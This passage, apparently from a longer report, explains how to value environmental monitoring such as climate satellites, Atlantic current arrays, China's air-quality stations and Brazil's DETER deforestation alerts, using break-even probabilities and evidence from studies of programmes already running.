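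When the evidence is too thin to say how likely people are to use the data, an analyst can calculate how likely they would have to be. Let *C* be the yearly cost of the system and *V* its yearly value if people use it. If failing to use the data does no harm, the break-even probability of use is:

*q* = *C*/*V*

Stroming and colleagues put the cost of processing and distributing the satellite data at about $141,000 a year, treating the satellites as already paid for. If Utah Lake were the only user and had a bloom like that of 2017 every year, managers would have to act on the images at least 38 per cent of the time for the benefits to cover that cost. With a three-day delay for testing and putting up signs, the figure rises to 67 per cent. If the images gained managers only two days, the data would not pay for themselves however often managers acted on them. But the same service covers large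 lakes across the United States, so the benefits at Utah Lake alone do not have to cover the whole cost.

The formula changes if people give up an existing precaution because they expect to use the data. Let *M* be their yearly loss if they then fail to do so. The break-even probability becomes:

*q* = (*C* + *M*)/(*V* + *M*)

Suppose the town's new gauge costs €90,000 a year. If the town would do nothing without the gauge, *V* is €600,000 and *M* is zero, so the gauge pays for itself if the town acts on 15 per cent of the warnings. If the town takes down its permanent barriers because it is relying on the gauge, *V* is €150,000 and *M* is €450,000, so the town has to act on 90 per cent of the warnings for the gauge to pay for itself. A town that has acted on 60 per cent of past warnings should therefore buy the gauge in the first case and keep its barriers in the second.

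## Valuing earlier detection of slow change

The town's gauge warns of a flood a day ahead, but warming, rising seas and weakening ocean currents take decades to stand out from natural ups and downs. A better instrument mostly lets people detect such a trend sooner, so its value depends on how many years they gain and how they use that time.

### How long the record has to be

To value a proposed climate satellite, Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, start from a formula for the uncertainty of a measured trend:

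variance of the trend = (12/*T*³) × (σ₁²τ₁ + σ₂²τ₂ + σ₃²τ₃)

*T* is the length of the record in years. The three terms in the brackets stand for natural variability, drift in the instrument's calibration, and the places and times a satellite's orbit misses. Each σ² is the variance of the errors from one source, and each τ is roughly how many years such an error lasts. Long-lasting errors do more harm because ten readings with the same error are little better than one.

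The variance of the estimated trend is inversely proportional to the cube of the record's length. Doubling the length gives twice as many independent readings, which halves the variance, and spreads them over twice the time, which reduces it by a further factor of four.

The cube also limits how much a better instrument can shorten the record. For a given certainty, the length needed is proportional to the cube root of the noise in the brackets. Halving the noise variance multiplies the length by 0.5^(1/3) = 0.79, which would shorten a 30-year record to about 24 years. Halving the length would require removing seven eighths of the noise.

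*Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2016) considers measurements of how much sunlight clouds reflect. The table applies the formula to the paper's noise figures and shows how long an observer would typically wait to be 95 per cent sure that the trend was above a threshold, if the true trend exceeded it by half a percentage point per decade.

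| Instrument | Noise in the brackets | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing satellite sensors | 10.3 | 51 |
| The same sensors, calibrated by the proposed satellite | 0.56 | 19 |
| Perfect sensors | 0.29 | 16 |

Almost all the noise in the existing sensors comes from calibration, and removing most of it shortens the wait for detection by 32 years. This fits the claim in NASA's *CLARREO Pathfinder* (2025) that higher accuracy reveals changes decades sooner. Perfect sensors would shorten the wait by less than four more years, because natural variability would remain. The wait also depends on the trend. If the trend were only a quarter of a point above the threshold, every record in the table would have to be 59 per cent longer.

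### The CLARREO valuation

The proposed satellite was the Climate Absolute Radiance and Refractivity Observatory (CLARREO). The US National Academies had recommended it because existing satellites were not accurate enough to measure climate trends well. Cooke and colleagues estimated its value by simulation:

1. Draw a value for *climate sensitivity*, which is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled.
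2. Use DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, to calculate how fast the world would warm under business as usual.
3. Find the year in which CLARREO would make observers 95 per cent sure that warming exceeds 0.2°C per decade, and the later year in which the existing satellites would.
4. Switch the world to a lower emissions path in each of those years.
5. Calculate the net benefit of each switch, which is the climate damage avoided minus the cost of cutting emissions, and subtract one from the other.
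6. Repeat for 924 draws and average.

The trigger in the third step goes off when:

observed warming per decade > 0.2 + 1.65 × 10 × σ

Here σ is the square root of the trend's variance, the 10 converts a yearly rate to a decadal one, and 1.65 standard deviations correspond to 95 per cent confidence. If climate sensitivity is between 3.4 and 4.7°C, CLARREO reaches the trigger in 2040. The existing satellites reach it by 2040 only if sensitivity is above 8.5°C, and CLARREO would then reach it by 2035.

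The table gives CLARREO's advantage over the existing satellites in trillions of 2008 dollars.

| Path after the trigger | 2.5% discount rate | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate cuts (best for a sensitivity of 3°C) | 9.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Cuts aimed at limiting warming to 2.5°C | 15.4 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| Steep cuts (from the Stern Review) | 14.7 | 6.5 | −1.2 |
| Path chosen when the trigger goes off | 16.7 | 9.0 | 1.07 |

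The last row gives the main result. An early trigger implies a high sensitivity, which favours steep cuts, and a late one favours moderate cuts. Being able to choose between them adds little value, because steep cuts are clearly best only at sensitivities above 6°C, which have a 10 per cent probability.

The headline figures are probably slightly too high. For each trigger year, Cooke and colleagues pick the path on which CLARREO's advantage is largest, whereas a government would pick the path with the highest net benefit. At 2.5 per cent, a government that had to choose one path in advance would get the highest net benefit from steep cuts with either system. CLARREO's advantage on that path is $14.7 trillion, but they treat the $15.4 trillion in the row above as the best result.

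An earlier version, *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems* (Cooke, Wielicki and colleagues, 2013), counted only avoided damage and put the value at $2 trillion to $30 trillion. For moderate emissions cuts at a 3 per cent discount rate, subtracting the cost of the cuts roughly halves the value, from $11.7 trillion to $5.9 trillion. Requiring 97.5 per cent confidence instead of 95 raised CLARREO's value in the earlier version to $14.2 trillion, because the stricter standard delays detection more for the less accurate satellites.

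The simulation gives each sensitivity a single trigger date, so it contains no false alarms. Real governments would check the record every year, and each check would be another chance for a run of warm years to trigger an expensive policy by mistake.

### Why acting sooner can be worth less

Steep cuts at a 5 per cent discount rate lose money whichever satellites trigger them, and Cooke and colleagues write that "it is better to make a bad decision later rather than earlier". The net loss is $0.35 trillion if the world waits for the existing satellites and $1.56 trillion if it acts on CLARREO, so using the better instrument leaves the world $1.2 trillion worse off.

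The loss comes from timing. Suppose €1 million spent on cutting emissions today prevents €10 million of damage in 60 years. At a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, preventing that damage has a present value of €2.3 million, so the spending is worthwhile. At 5 per cent, the present value is only €0.53 million, and the spending loses €0.47 million. Postponing both the spending and the benefit by ten years would reduce the present value of the loss to €0.29 million, because the loss would be discounted over ten more years.

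This is consistent with the rule that free information cannot harm a single decision maker who uses it well, because the simulation requires steep cuts once the trigger goes off, even if they cost more than they save. When the simulation allows a choice among the paths, the value at 5 per cent is positive again.

### Whether the world would switch

The trigger has since had something close to a real test. *Indicators of Global Climate Change*, a yearly scientific update, put human-caused warming at 0.27°C per decade for 2015–2024 in its 2025 edition, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. Observers, relying mainly on thermometers and ocean buoys, were therefore about 95 per cent sure that the rate exceeded 0.2°C. No coordinated switch followed, and in January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement. The Global Carbon Project projected total emissions of about 11.5 billion tonnes of carbon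 for 2025, compared with 12.4 billion on the study's business-as-usual path, 10.0 billion on its moderate path and 5.0 billion on its steep path. Cheaper solar power and policies adopted years earlier are likelier reasons than a measured rate of warming for emissions being slightly below business as usual.

The test is not exact. Cooke and colleagues start counting in 2020 and assume that by then scientists have a much better measurement of how far airborne particles cool the planet. Without that measurement, a given rate of warming is weak evidence about climate sensitivity. But the trigger rule uses only the rate of warming, and the comparison leaves out the surface thermometers that have already measured it. The counterfactual therefore includes too little information, which is a common error.

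The switch is also unrealistically abrupt because emissions drop at once to the new path. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this "cliff". Switching from business as usual to the steep path in 2045 would cut the world's emissions by three quarters.

Their defence is that any such calculation has to assume some use for the data, and that this assumption "is not a prediction of societal behavior". This is reasonable when the aim is to compare instruments, since the same assumption applies to all of them. They found that more accurate cloud measurements were worth roughly twice as much as more accurate temperature measurements, and *Monetizing the Value of Measurements of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2020) again ranked clouds first. The defence fails when the dollar figure is used to argue for spending. Slides from a webinar at EIEE, a European institute for environmental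 economics, list a return of $50 per dollar invested, a figure that ignores the cost of cutting emissions and assumes that the world switches to lower emissions.

The slides put the extra cost of an advanced climate observing system at about $10 billion a year, or $200 billion to $250 billion in present value over 30 years. The system would break even if the probability of a switch equaled this cost divided by the value.

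| Discount rate | Value if the world switches | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $16.7 trillion | 1.2–1.5% |
| 3% | $9.0 trillion | 2.2–2.8% |
| 5% | $1.07 trillion | 19–23% |

The calculation is rough because the cost covers a whole observing system, while the value comes from one trend measured more accurately. Cooke and colleagues say that the value belongs to a complete system that does not yet exist. Such a system would have other uses, which would lower the break-even probability. The cost is also a present value, discounted at roughly 2.5 to 3 per cent. At 5 per cent, $10 billion a year for 30 years comes to $154 billion, and the last probability falls to 14 per cent.

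The required 2 or 3 per cent is the chance that governments are waiting for this measurement, will cut emissions when it arrives, and would otherwise do nothing until the older satellites catch up. If they act earlier for other reasons, or ignore both systems, the better satellite adds no value through this decision. It is hard to name a government that has tied its emissions to a measured rate of warming, so even 2 per cent may be optimistic for the response the study modelled. The case for the satellite is stronger if many smaller decisions depend on the same trend, but the study did not value those.

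The full mission has not flown. According to NASA's *CLARREO Pathfinder Mission Timeline*, the agency approved a smaller demonstration in April 2016, planning to launch it to the International Space Station in 2020 and run it for about two years. It launched on 15 May 2026, and NASA announced its first measurements in July. The instrument measures reflected sunlight 5 to 10 times more accurately than existing sensors, which makes it relevant to the cloud valuation. It does not take the infrared temperature measurements that the $9 trillion estimate depends on, and two years of data cannot reveal a trend over decades. Its main use is to calibrate other satellites and show that this accuracy is possible in orbit.

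### Waiting to learn

Decision makers must also choose how to act while a slow trend is still uncertain. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision maker who expects to learn more should be warier of irreversible actions. *Quasi-option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open because information will arrive later.

Suppose a coastal authority can let a developer build on low-lying land now or decide in ten years. Using the land for the first ten years is worth €4 million. After that, the buildings will be worth €30 million if the sea rises slowly, but will cost €40 million if it rises fast. The probability of a fast rise is 40 per cent. Building now is worth 4 + 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 40 = €6 million. Building in ten years, with no new information, is worth €2 million, so building now looks better.

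But if an ocean monitoring programme will show within ten years how fast the sea is rising, the authority can wait and build only if the rise is slow. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 30 = €18 million. The quasi-option value is 18 − 2 = €16 million, which is more than the €4 million lost by leaving the land empty. If the first ten years of use were worth more than €16 million, the authority should build at once despite the risk.

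Waiting helps only if somebody collects the data and the answer comes in time. If the chance of an answer within ten years is *r*, the quasi-option value is 16*r*, and waiting is worthwhile only if *r* is above 25 per cent. Closing the monitoring programme reduces *r* to zero and makes it right to build now. The loss from closing a programme therefore includes the value of every choice that people have kept open to wait for its results.

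Sometimes waiting is itself the irreversible choice. Suppose emissions will push an ocean current past a point of no return with a probability of 20 per cent, at a cost of 100, and that cutting emissions beforehand prevents this at a cost of 10. Cutting now costs 10, while never cutting costs 20 on average. A government that waits for a warning pays 2 on average if the warning is sure to come in time, since it cuts only when necessary. If *s* is the chance that a warning comes before the point of no return, the expected cost of waiting is:

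2*s* + 20(1 − *s*) = 20 − 18*s*

This is below 10 only if *s* is above 56 per cent. With a slower system, the government should cut now, and the system is worth nothing for the decision to start. Above 56 per cent, each further 10 percentage points adds 1.8, so the value of speed is flat at first and then rises, like the value of accuracy on the Weser.

A government that cuts first could still benefit from monitoring, because monitoring might show when to stop. There is an 80 per cent chance that the cuts are unnecessary, and if the record showed this after half the money had been spent, the government would save 5.

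### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. Many climate models predict that greenhouse gases will weaken it, and some that it could collapse. *Early detection of changes in the North Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Keller, Deutsch and colleagues, 2007), published when regular measurement had only just begun, examined whether monitoring could detect the change before a collapse became unavoidable. It found that ship surveys every decade or so might well fail, because they were too infrequent and their errors too large. More frequent and more accurate observations would detect a change sooner.

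Keller and colleagues also found that a confident early prediction of a collapse could be worth orders of magnitude more than typical ocean observing systems cost. But this is the value of predicting a collapse, and an observing system detects a weakening, which may or may not end in one. They acknowledged that finding a feasible system that could deliver such a prediction remained an open challenge. Their result shows how much is at stake, but it cannot be used as the value of any particular array.

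Two lines of moored instruments now measure the circulation across the whole Atlantic, RAPID at 26.5°N since 2004 and OSNAP further north since 2014. In September 2025, the National Oceanography Centre's *Latest RAPID data charts the weakening trend in the AMOC* reported a weakening of 0.9 ± 0.7 sverdrups (million cubic metres of water a second) per decade over 20 years. The centre's scientists want observations to continue until at least 2034 to distinguish a lasting trend from natural variation.

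Others expect a longer wait. McCarthy, Hug and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and noise in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation at 26°N*, calculate that the change is unlikely to exceed twice the natural noise until the 2040s, or three times until the 2060s. Plymouth Marine Laboratory (2026) cites an estimate that about 60 years of continuous observations are needed to detect it. The disagreement is partly over how much certainty to require, and probably also over how slowly the circulation varies naturally. Natural swings that last decades have a large τ in the trend formula, and a 20-year record is too short to measure them well.

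Combining data from several arrays may shorten the time needed to detect a slow change. A 2026 study of four arrays found that the AMOC had weakened consistently along the western side of the North Atlantic over about 20 years. But as ICCI's *Increasing Evidence of AMOC Weakening Across the North Atlantic* (2026) points out, the circulation has strengthened along the eastern side, so the total may have changed less.

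The record has already been useful, although it hasn't settled the trend. McCarthy and colleagues found the measured weakening inconsistent with a collapse in the middle of this century, which matters to anyone planning for the worst case. The array has also shown how a false alarm could happen. In 2009–2010 RAPID recorded a sharp drop that looked like the early stages of a collapse, and a government with a simple trigger rule might have acted on it. With more years of data, researchers attributed the drop partly to unusual winds.

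New evidence keeps moving opinion in both directions on how much the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) will weaken. *AMOC Observation as Critical Infrastructure* (Gunnarsson, Chafik and colleagues, 2026), a report for Nordic ministers, describes a study that used observations to correct climate models. The correction raised the predicted weakening by 2100 from 32 ± 37 per cent to 51 ± 8 per cent. *Shifting currents* (Voosen, 2026) reports new data suggesting that the circulation may withstand warming better than scientists had feared.

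### What a gap would cost

A gap in the record is permanent, but how much it harms the trend estimate depends on whether the new instruments agree with the old ones. The table gives trend uncertainties in sverdrups per decade, calculated by applying the trend formula to RAPID's ± 0.7 and assuming that the array stops from 2027 to 2032.

| | Uncertainty in 2034 | Uncertainty in 2044 |
|---|---|---|
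| No gap | ± 0.38 | ± 0.25 |
| Gap, and the new readings match the old | ± 0.45 | ± 0.25 |
| Gap, with an unknown shift between old and new readings | ± 0.57 | ± 0.53 |

If the new array's readings match the old array's, the gap hardly matters by 2044, because the trend estimate depends mostly on the two ends of the record. If the new array reads slightly higher or lower by an unknown amount, analysts cannot compare the two periods and must estimate the trend within each. Twelve years of new data would then improve the estimate very little. The real case would lie between these rows, since oceanographers can calibrate moored instruments but may not be able to rebuild the array exactly. The calculation also assumes that natural swings are short, and slower swings would make every figure larger.

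Accurate calibration therefore limits the harm from gaps in observations, as NASA argues for Pathfinder. But it cannot restore the warning lost during the missing years. Gunnarsson and colleagues expect the arrays would take years to restart.

### Who pays for the arrays

RAPID depends on funding from two American agencies and one British agency. Gunnarsson and colleagues warned in May 2026 that losing any of the three would end the record. The US National Science Foundation's grant was due to end in June 2026, and its renewal was uncertain. The US government's 2027 budget proposal would abolish the office that runs the other American part. The British funding nominally lasts until 2029 but is at risk from 2027.

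OSNAP costs about €7 million to €8 million a year and depends on five countries, with the United States paying about half. The Dutch share is about €0.8 million, and a single researcher has kept it funded for 12 years by winning five consecutive grants. Without the Dutch moorings, there would be no measurement across the whole ocean. The national contributions are therefore extreme complements, and a ministry that values its own moorings separately will badly underestimate what it would lose by withdrawing them.

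Gunnarsson and colleagues estimate that replacing US funding for the Atlantic arrays would take €7 million to €10 million a year. Over 20 years, at a 3 per cent discount rate, that comes to €104 million to €149 million. They also cite an estimate that a weakening circulation could raise sea level along European coasts by up to about 50 centimetres. If knowing this earlier would save €5 billion on sea walls built to the wrong height, a 2 to 3 per cent chance that planners would use the data this way would be enough for the arrays to pay for themselves. The €5 billion is illustrative, but a change in sea wall plans is more plausible than a worldwide change in emissions, because a coastal authority can act alone and has to choose a height anyway.

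Funding improved only partly during 2026. The National Science Foundation's reversal in June saved the Ocean Observatories Initiative, but Mulkey reported that other ocean research programmes were still running out of money. In October, the National Oceanography Centre's *Latest AMOC data continues to show a weakening trend* (2026) announced a further RAPID update. That update is not evidence that funding is secure for the next few years, because ships collect data from the moored instruments only about every two years, long after funders have paid to deploy them.

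In June, the European Union launched OceanEye, a programme to help fill the gap left by the United States, though with much less money, according to *Europe pours money into ocean research as Trump guts science funding* (Gros, 2026). Its initial €50 million would cover the American shortfall for at least five years, but Gunnarsson and colleagues note that it pays for coordination, not observations.

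## Evidence from programmes already running

Once a monitoring system is running, economists can measure how people respond to its data, but they still have to estimate what would have happened without the data. Comparing the years before and after the launch is seldom enough, because other things change too. A convincing study needs a comparison group that lacked the data for a reason unrelated to how much its members stood to gain from it.

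### Where the comparison comes from

Economists have found such groups in four main ways.

| Design | Comparison | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered roll-out | Places that get the data earlier and later | The effect of having the data sooner | Effects that reach every place at once; long-run effects, once every place has the data |
| Accidental gaps | Places and times with and without a blocked view | The effect of losing some data from a working system | The effect of having no system |
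| Forecast errors | Events with more and less accurate forecasts | The value of a slightly better forecast | The value of having forecasts at all |
| Randomised access | People who do and do not receive data, chosen by lottery | The effect of the data on those people | Effects that appear only when everyone has the data, such as changes in crop prices |

Suppose deaths fall by 3 per cent in cities that have just received air monitors and by 1 per cent in cities still waiting for them. Economists would attribute the difference of 2 percentage points to the monitors. This estimate is right only if deaths in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the monitors, so economists check whether the trends matched before the launch. Choosing at random which cities get monitors first removes the need for this assumption, but some information, such as a public weather forecast, is hard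 to withhold from randomly chosen towns.

### China's air-quality programme

Until 2013, people in China had almost no timely information about fine particles (PM2.5), probably the country's most harmful air pollutant. The official pollution index did not include them. Local governments ran the monitoring stations used for the index, and researchers have found widespread manipulation of the readings. Newspapers often reported smog as fog.

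The central government then installed more than 1,400 stations in 337 cities, which hold about 98 per cent of the population, and published the readings in real time. It controlled the stations itself to prevent tampering. The programme had to reach 74 major cities by the end of 2012, a second group by October 2013 and the rest by November 2014. A city's deadline depended mainly on its administrative rank and on designations it had received by 2007.

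In *From Fog to Smog*, Barwick, Li and colleagues (2024) used the roll-out to measure the programme's effects and concluded that its health benefits exceeded its costs by an order of magnitude. The detailed figures here come from the May 2023 revision of their working paper.

They examined how strongly shopping and deaths varied with pollution from week to week, and whether that link changed when a city joined the programme:

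outcome = α × log(pollution) + β × log(pollution) × *J* + controls

*J* is 0 before the city joins and 1 afterwards, so α is the link before monitoring and β is the change in that link. If people use the readings to avoid bad air, they should make fewer shopping trips in polluted weeks than before, and the same pollution should kill fewer of them, so both values of β would be negative. The controls allow for the season, the year, each city's own trend and permanent differences between cities.

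Other influences on both pollution and deaths can distort α, but they do not distort β as long as they work the same way before and after the city joins. Barwick and colleagues also measured pollution by satellite throughout, because the new monitors provided no readings from before their installation.

People reacted quickly. Internet searches for "smog" rose 25-fold in the month the programme began, and air purifier sales roughly doubled within a year of a city joining. Card purchases in physical shops, which had not varied with pollution before monitoring, began to fall in polluted weeks, mainly in supermarkets, restaurants and entertainment venues, where people can put off a visit. Barwick and colleagues say that a doubling of pollution reduced purchases by 1.4 per cent, but their estimated elasticity of 0.014 implies a fall of about 1 per cent.

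The US embassy in Beijing began measuring PM2.5 in 2008 and posted hourly readings on Twitter, which is not accessible in China. Before 2013, neither searches nor purchases in the city followed these readings. An analyst who assumed that residents would have relied on them without the new monitors would therefore have undervalued the monitors.

### Fewer deaths, and what they are worth

Barwick and colleagues studied deaths using records from 131 cities. After monitoring began, the elasticity of deaths with respect to pollution fell by 0.013 to 0.023. Deaths from heart and lung disease and deaths among people aged 60 and over accounted for most of the change. Deaths from injuries, which air pollution should not affect, did not change, so a general improvement in health is less likely to explain the result.

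Barwick and colleagues then multiply 2.3 per cent by the 4.97 million deaths a year among people aged 60 and over, and conclude that the programme prevents 114,330 deaths a year. This is the weakest step in the study, because the 2.3 per cent measures how much less deaths rise when pollution rises by a given proportion. To convert it into a number of deaths, an analyst also needs to know the pollution level at which the information starts to save lives.

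Another comparison in the same paper avoids this problem by matching cities that had monitors with similar cities still waiting for them. Deaths fell by 1.64 per cent on average, though the estimate is imprecise, and by nearly 4 per cent in the most polluted fifth of weeks. A 1.64 per cent fall in the same 4.97 million deaths would be about 82,000 fewer deaths a year.

The 2023 revision values each prevented death at about RMB 490,000, which gives RMB 56.2 billion a year. Assuming that illness costs two thirds as much as death, it adds RMB 37.1 billion for avoided illness, which brings the total to RMB 93.3 billion ($14.9 billion).

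Barwick and colleagues value each avoided death by adjusting an American value of a statistical life of $2.3 million for Chinese incomes and the age of the people saved. Americans earn about nine times as much, and the value of a statistical life changes by about 1.2 per cent for each 1 per cent change in income. To adjust for income, they divide by 9 × 1.2 = 10.8, but the 1.2 is an elasticity and should be an exponent, which makes the divisor 9^1.2, or about 14. Correcting this would lower the total benefit to about RMB 72 billion. However, they deliberately start from a low American figure. Using the US Environmental Protection Agency's recommended value of about $8.9 million would nearly quadruple the benefit.

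Earlier drafts gave larger totals.

| Version | Yearly benefit (RMB billion) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 130 | What people pay for cleaner air |
| 2019 | 520 | Value of a statistical life, adjusted for age |
| May 2020 | At least 122 | Value of a statistical life plus healthcare costs |
| May 2023 | At least 93.3 | Value of a statistical life plus healthcare costs |

Barwick and colleagues reported the two 2019 figures together, and the fourfold difference between them comes only from how health is valued. The estimated effect on shopping also shrank. Barwick and colleagues put it at 3 per cent in their May 2020 draft, about twice the later figure, and they say in the 2023 revision that allowing for each city's own trend makes the estimates more conservative. They also found in the 2020 draft that homes within three kilometres of the Beijing area's largest polluters lost 9 per cent of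 their value relative to homes further away, but the main text of the 2023 revision leaves housing out.

The programme costs RMB 9.5 billion a year. Households spend an extra RMB 7.5 billion of this on purifiers and masks, and the shopping they give up accounts for as much as RMB 1.9 billion. Running the monitors costs about RMB 0.1 billion a year, after a set-up cost of at most RMB 2 billion. A study that counted only the agency's running costs would miss about 99 per cent of the annual total. This total excludes medicines, missed outdoor exercise and the cost of moving to a cleaner area.

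The conclusion that the programme was worthwhile does not depend on the exact number of deaths prevented. With the 2023 valuation, the benefits would still cover the costs if the monitors prevented about 11,600 deaths a year, a tenth of the published estimate.

### Clouds over the Amazon

Since 2004, Brazil's DETER system has compared satellite images of the Amazon to find newly cleared forest and sent alerts to the federal environmental police. Most clearing is illegal. Officers who arrive while it is still going on can seize or destroy tractors and other expensive equipment, but before DETER they usually arrived too late.

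Enforcement officers go where clearing is worst, so comparing fines and clearing directly makes enforcement look useless, as Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2019) found in *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*. They solved this problem by using cloud cover as an *instrumental variable*, an outside influence on enforcement that is unrelated to how much forest people are clearing. Clouds hide the ground from the satellite and prevent alerts, so fewer officers go to a municipality in an unusually cloudy year.

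The design relies on clouds affecting clearing only through enforcement. Clouds also bring rain, which can affect decisions to clear land, so Assunção and colleagues controlled for rainfall and temperature. They measured cleared forest with a separate yearly survey, which used sharper images taken mostly in the dry season, and accounted for areas that clouds hid from that survey too.

Across 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016, a typical increase in cloud cover reduced the number of fines by nearly 25 per cent, and forest clearing rose the following year. From this, Assunção and colleagues calculated that halving enforcement would increase clearing by 44 per cent. When clearing fell in one municipality, it also fell in neighbouring ones, so offenders do not seem to have moved there.

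They also simulated clearing under weaker enforcement. With none, people would have cleared 338,000 square kilometres, almost five times the actual area. With fines at their average level for 2002–2004, before DETER, they would have cleared 279,000. Enforcement therefore prevented about 27,000 square kilometres of clearing a year, of which about 21,000 was due to the increase in enforcement since DETER began. A university summary of the published article, *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (2023), puts the effect of stricter enforcement at more than 22,000 square kilometres a year.

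These totals are much less certain than the effect of a cloudy year. Clouds typically changed enforcement by a quarter, but the simulations extrapolate from that result to a world with no enforcement. Crediting DETER with the whole increase in fines since 2004 is also generous, because DETER was part of a wider government plan against deforestation.

The financial case has a large margin for error. The space institute and the environmental police had a combined budget of $685 million a year, and the forest saved held nearly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so avoiding each tonne of emissions cost at most $0.69. This assumes the saved forest is not cleared later.

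A team funded by the VALUABLES Consortium valued the same system by modelling what would have happened without it. According to Resources for the Future, the team estimated that DETER prevented about 470,000 square kilometres of clearing between 2001 and 2015, more than double the recorded deforestation. It valued DETER at $1 billion to $5.4 billion a year using people's willingness to pay for what the forest provides, and at $54 billion to $197 billion using the social cost of carbon. The estimated value therefore depends far more on the choice of price than on the disagreement about area.

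The satellites kept working after the study period, but deforestation rose to its highest rates in ten years. Jill Caviglia-Harris, who led the team, blames the Bolsonaro government's failure to enforce the law. An estimate of DETER's value based on the years of strong enforcement would have been badly wrong for the years that followed.

### A benefit nobody planned

DETER was built to protect trees, but *DETERing more than Deforestation* (Araujo, Possebom and Setti, 2025) used the same cloud design to test whether it also affected violence. In theory, enforcement could lower violence by reducing disputes over cleared land, or raise it by pushing people who had lived by clearing forest into other crimes.

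Researchers found that each additional fine reduced the homicide rate by 0.73 per 100,000 people. Scaled up to the whole region, this comes to 1,477 fewer killings a year, a drop of about 15 per cent. Even without counting the value of the forest, the benefit from fewer killings was at least 3.7 times the cost of enforcement.

The homicide rate in the Amazon municipalities rose by 57 per cent between 2006 and 2016, so a comparison over time would have suggested that enforcement increased homicides. The cloud design shows that the rate would have risen further with less enforcement. The homicide total has the same weakness as the deforestation total, because it applies the effect of a few extra fines to all fines. The main measure also includes suicides and deaths of undetermined intent, which Araujo and colleagues added because officials in the region often misclassify killings. They report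 similar results with other measures.

### Learning from forecast errors

Because hurricane forecasts can't be switched off for an experiment, researchers can instead compare the effects of more and less accurate forecasts. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied every hurricane that made landfall in the United States between 2005 and 2022. People and agencies spent more on protection beforehand when forecasts were worse, and total damage was significantly higher when a forecast underestimated the storm.

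According to the February 2026 revision of Molina and Rudik's paper, forecast improvements since 2007 have reduced the total cost of hurricanes by 19 per cent, or about $2 billion per storm. The summary of the paper on the National Bureau of Economic Research website gives 23 per cent with the same dollar figure, and says the benefits far exceed the yearly budget for all federal weather forecasting.

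The study estimates the value of the improvement, whatever caused it. A national programme to improve hurricane forecasts began at about the same time, but attributing all of the improvement to that programme would assume that forecasts would otherwise have stayed as they were in 2007. The result is also of little use for estimating what would happen if forecasts disappeared, since people would then face far larger errors than any in the data.

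Such a study needs to account for errors in both directions. Suppose a temperature forecast that is five degrees too mild causes ten extra deaths, while one that is five degrees too extreme prevents ten by making people more careful. Removing both errors would then leave the total number of deaths unchanged. More accurate forecasts save lives only if forecasts that are too mild cause more deaths than forecasts that are too extreme prevent.

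*Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) uses American records of deaths and temperature forecasts to measure how forecast errors affect deaths. Forecasts that were too mild increased deaths, and forecasts that were too extreme did not reduce them. The paper estimates that making forecasts 50 per cent more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year. Most people barely notice these routine forecasts, so the gain comes from a very small change in risk across a very large population.

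### Giving data out by lottery

Farmers in India have to decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment across 250 villages in Telangana, giving randomly chosen villages a forecast of the monsoon's start well in advance. Farmers who received a worse forecast than they had expected planted less land, while those who received a better one spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs.

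Averaging across all farmers would have hidden much of this response, because some did more and others did less. To detect it, the researchers had to ask farmers what they expected before giving them the forecast.

A smaller trial in Bangladesh shows how data can change behaviour without any measurable benefit. Resources for the Future describes how researchers gave households in 40 villages a phone app that used satellite data to predict local cholera risk each month. Other households received an identical-looking app with only fixed public information, and a third group received nothing. The second app allowed the researchers to tell whether people were responding to the satellite data or just to having an app that reminded them about cholera.

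Over eight months, people with the satellite app washed and bathed less in ponds. They did not wash their hands or treat their drinking water more often, and they reported as much cholera as before. They felt more confident, however, and were 21 per cent less likely to call diarrhoea a major concern. A survey of satisfied users would have made the app look like a success. The trial could have missed a modest reduction in cholera, since eight months in 40 villages may include too few cases to reveal one, and people may not recognise the disease.

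### Checking the assumptions of advance estimates

In all of these programmes, the share of people who acted on a warning was far below 100%, though many ex ante studies assume that everyone who receives one acts on it. In China, most shopping trips went ahead on polluted days. By these estimates, the programme still saved many lives, because a small change in behaviour across hundreds of millions of people has a large total effect.

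How quickly the benefits appeared depended on what people had to do. Chinese shoppers changed their habits almost as soon as the readings appeared, whereas the fall in deaths grew over several quarters. In the Amazon, Assunção and colleagues looked for an effect on forest clearing one year after enforcement, because offenders need time to learn that they are more likely to be caught. A study that counts a new system's full benefit from the first day will therefore overstate its value, although a delay of a year or so matters little if the system runs for 20 years.

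The benefits also depend on who can respond to the information. Deaths fell more in Chinese cities with more mobile phones, more hospitals and higher household electricity use. This fits the idea that people need a way to see the readings and the means to protect themselves. But cities with more phones differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that phones caused the larger fall in deaths.

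Analysts can also use measured behaviour to estimate the value of a system that does not exist yet. Another VALUABLES team used mobile-phone location data to model how visitors to 100 Californian lakes change their plans when officials announce an algal bloom. It then calculated that a perfect warning system would have been worth $2.46 million to these visitors from April to September 2019, or about 14 cents for each of 17 million visits. This is an upper limit on what a satellite service could be worth to lake visitors, but it excludes the value to officials who decide where to post warnings.

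The fall in homicides is harder to build into an advance estimate. No reasonable analyst in 2004 would have included it, and adding a percentage for unexpected benefits would be a guess. The theory behind the homicide study implies that unexpected harms are possible too. The practical answer is to collect data on a wide range of outcomes from the start, so that researchers can look for such effects later.

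### Which programmes get studied

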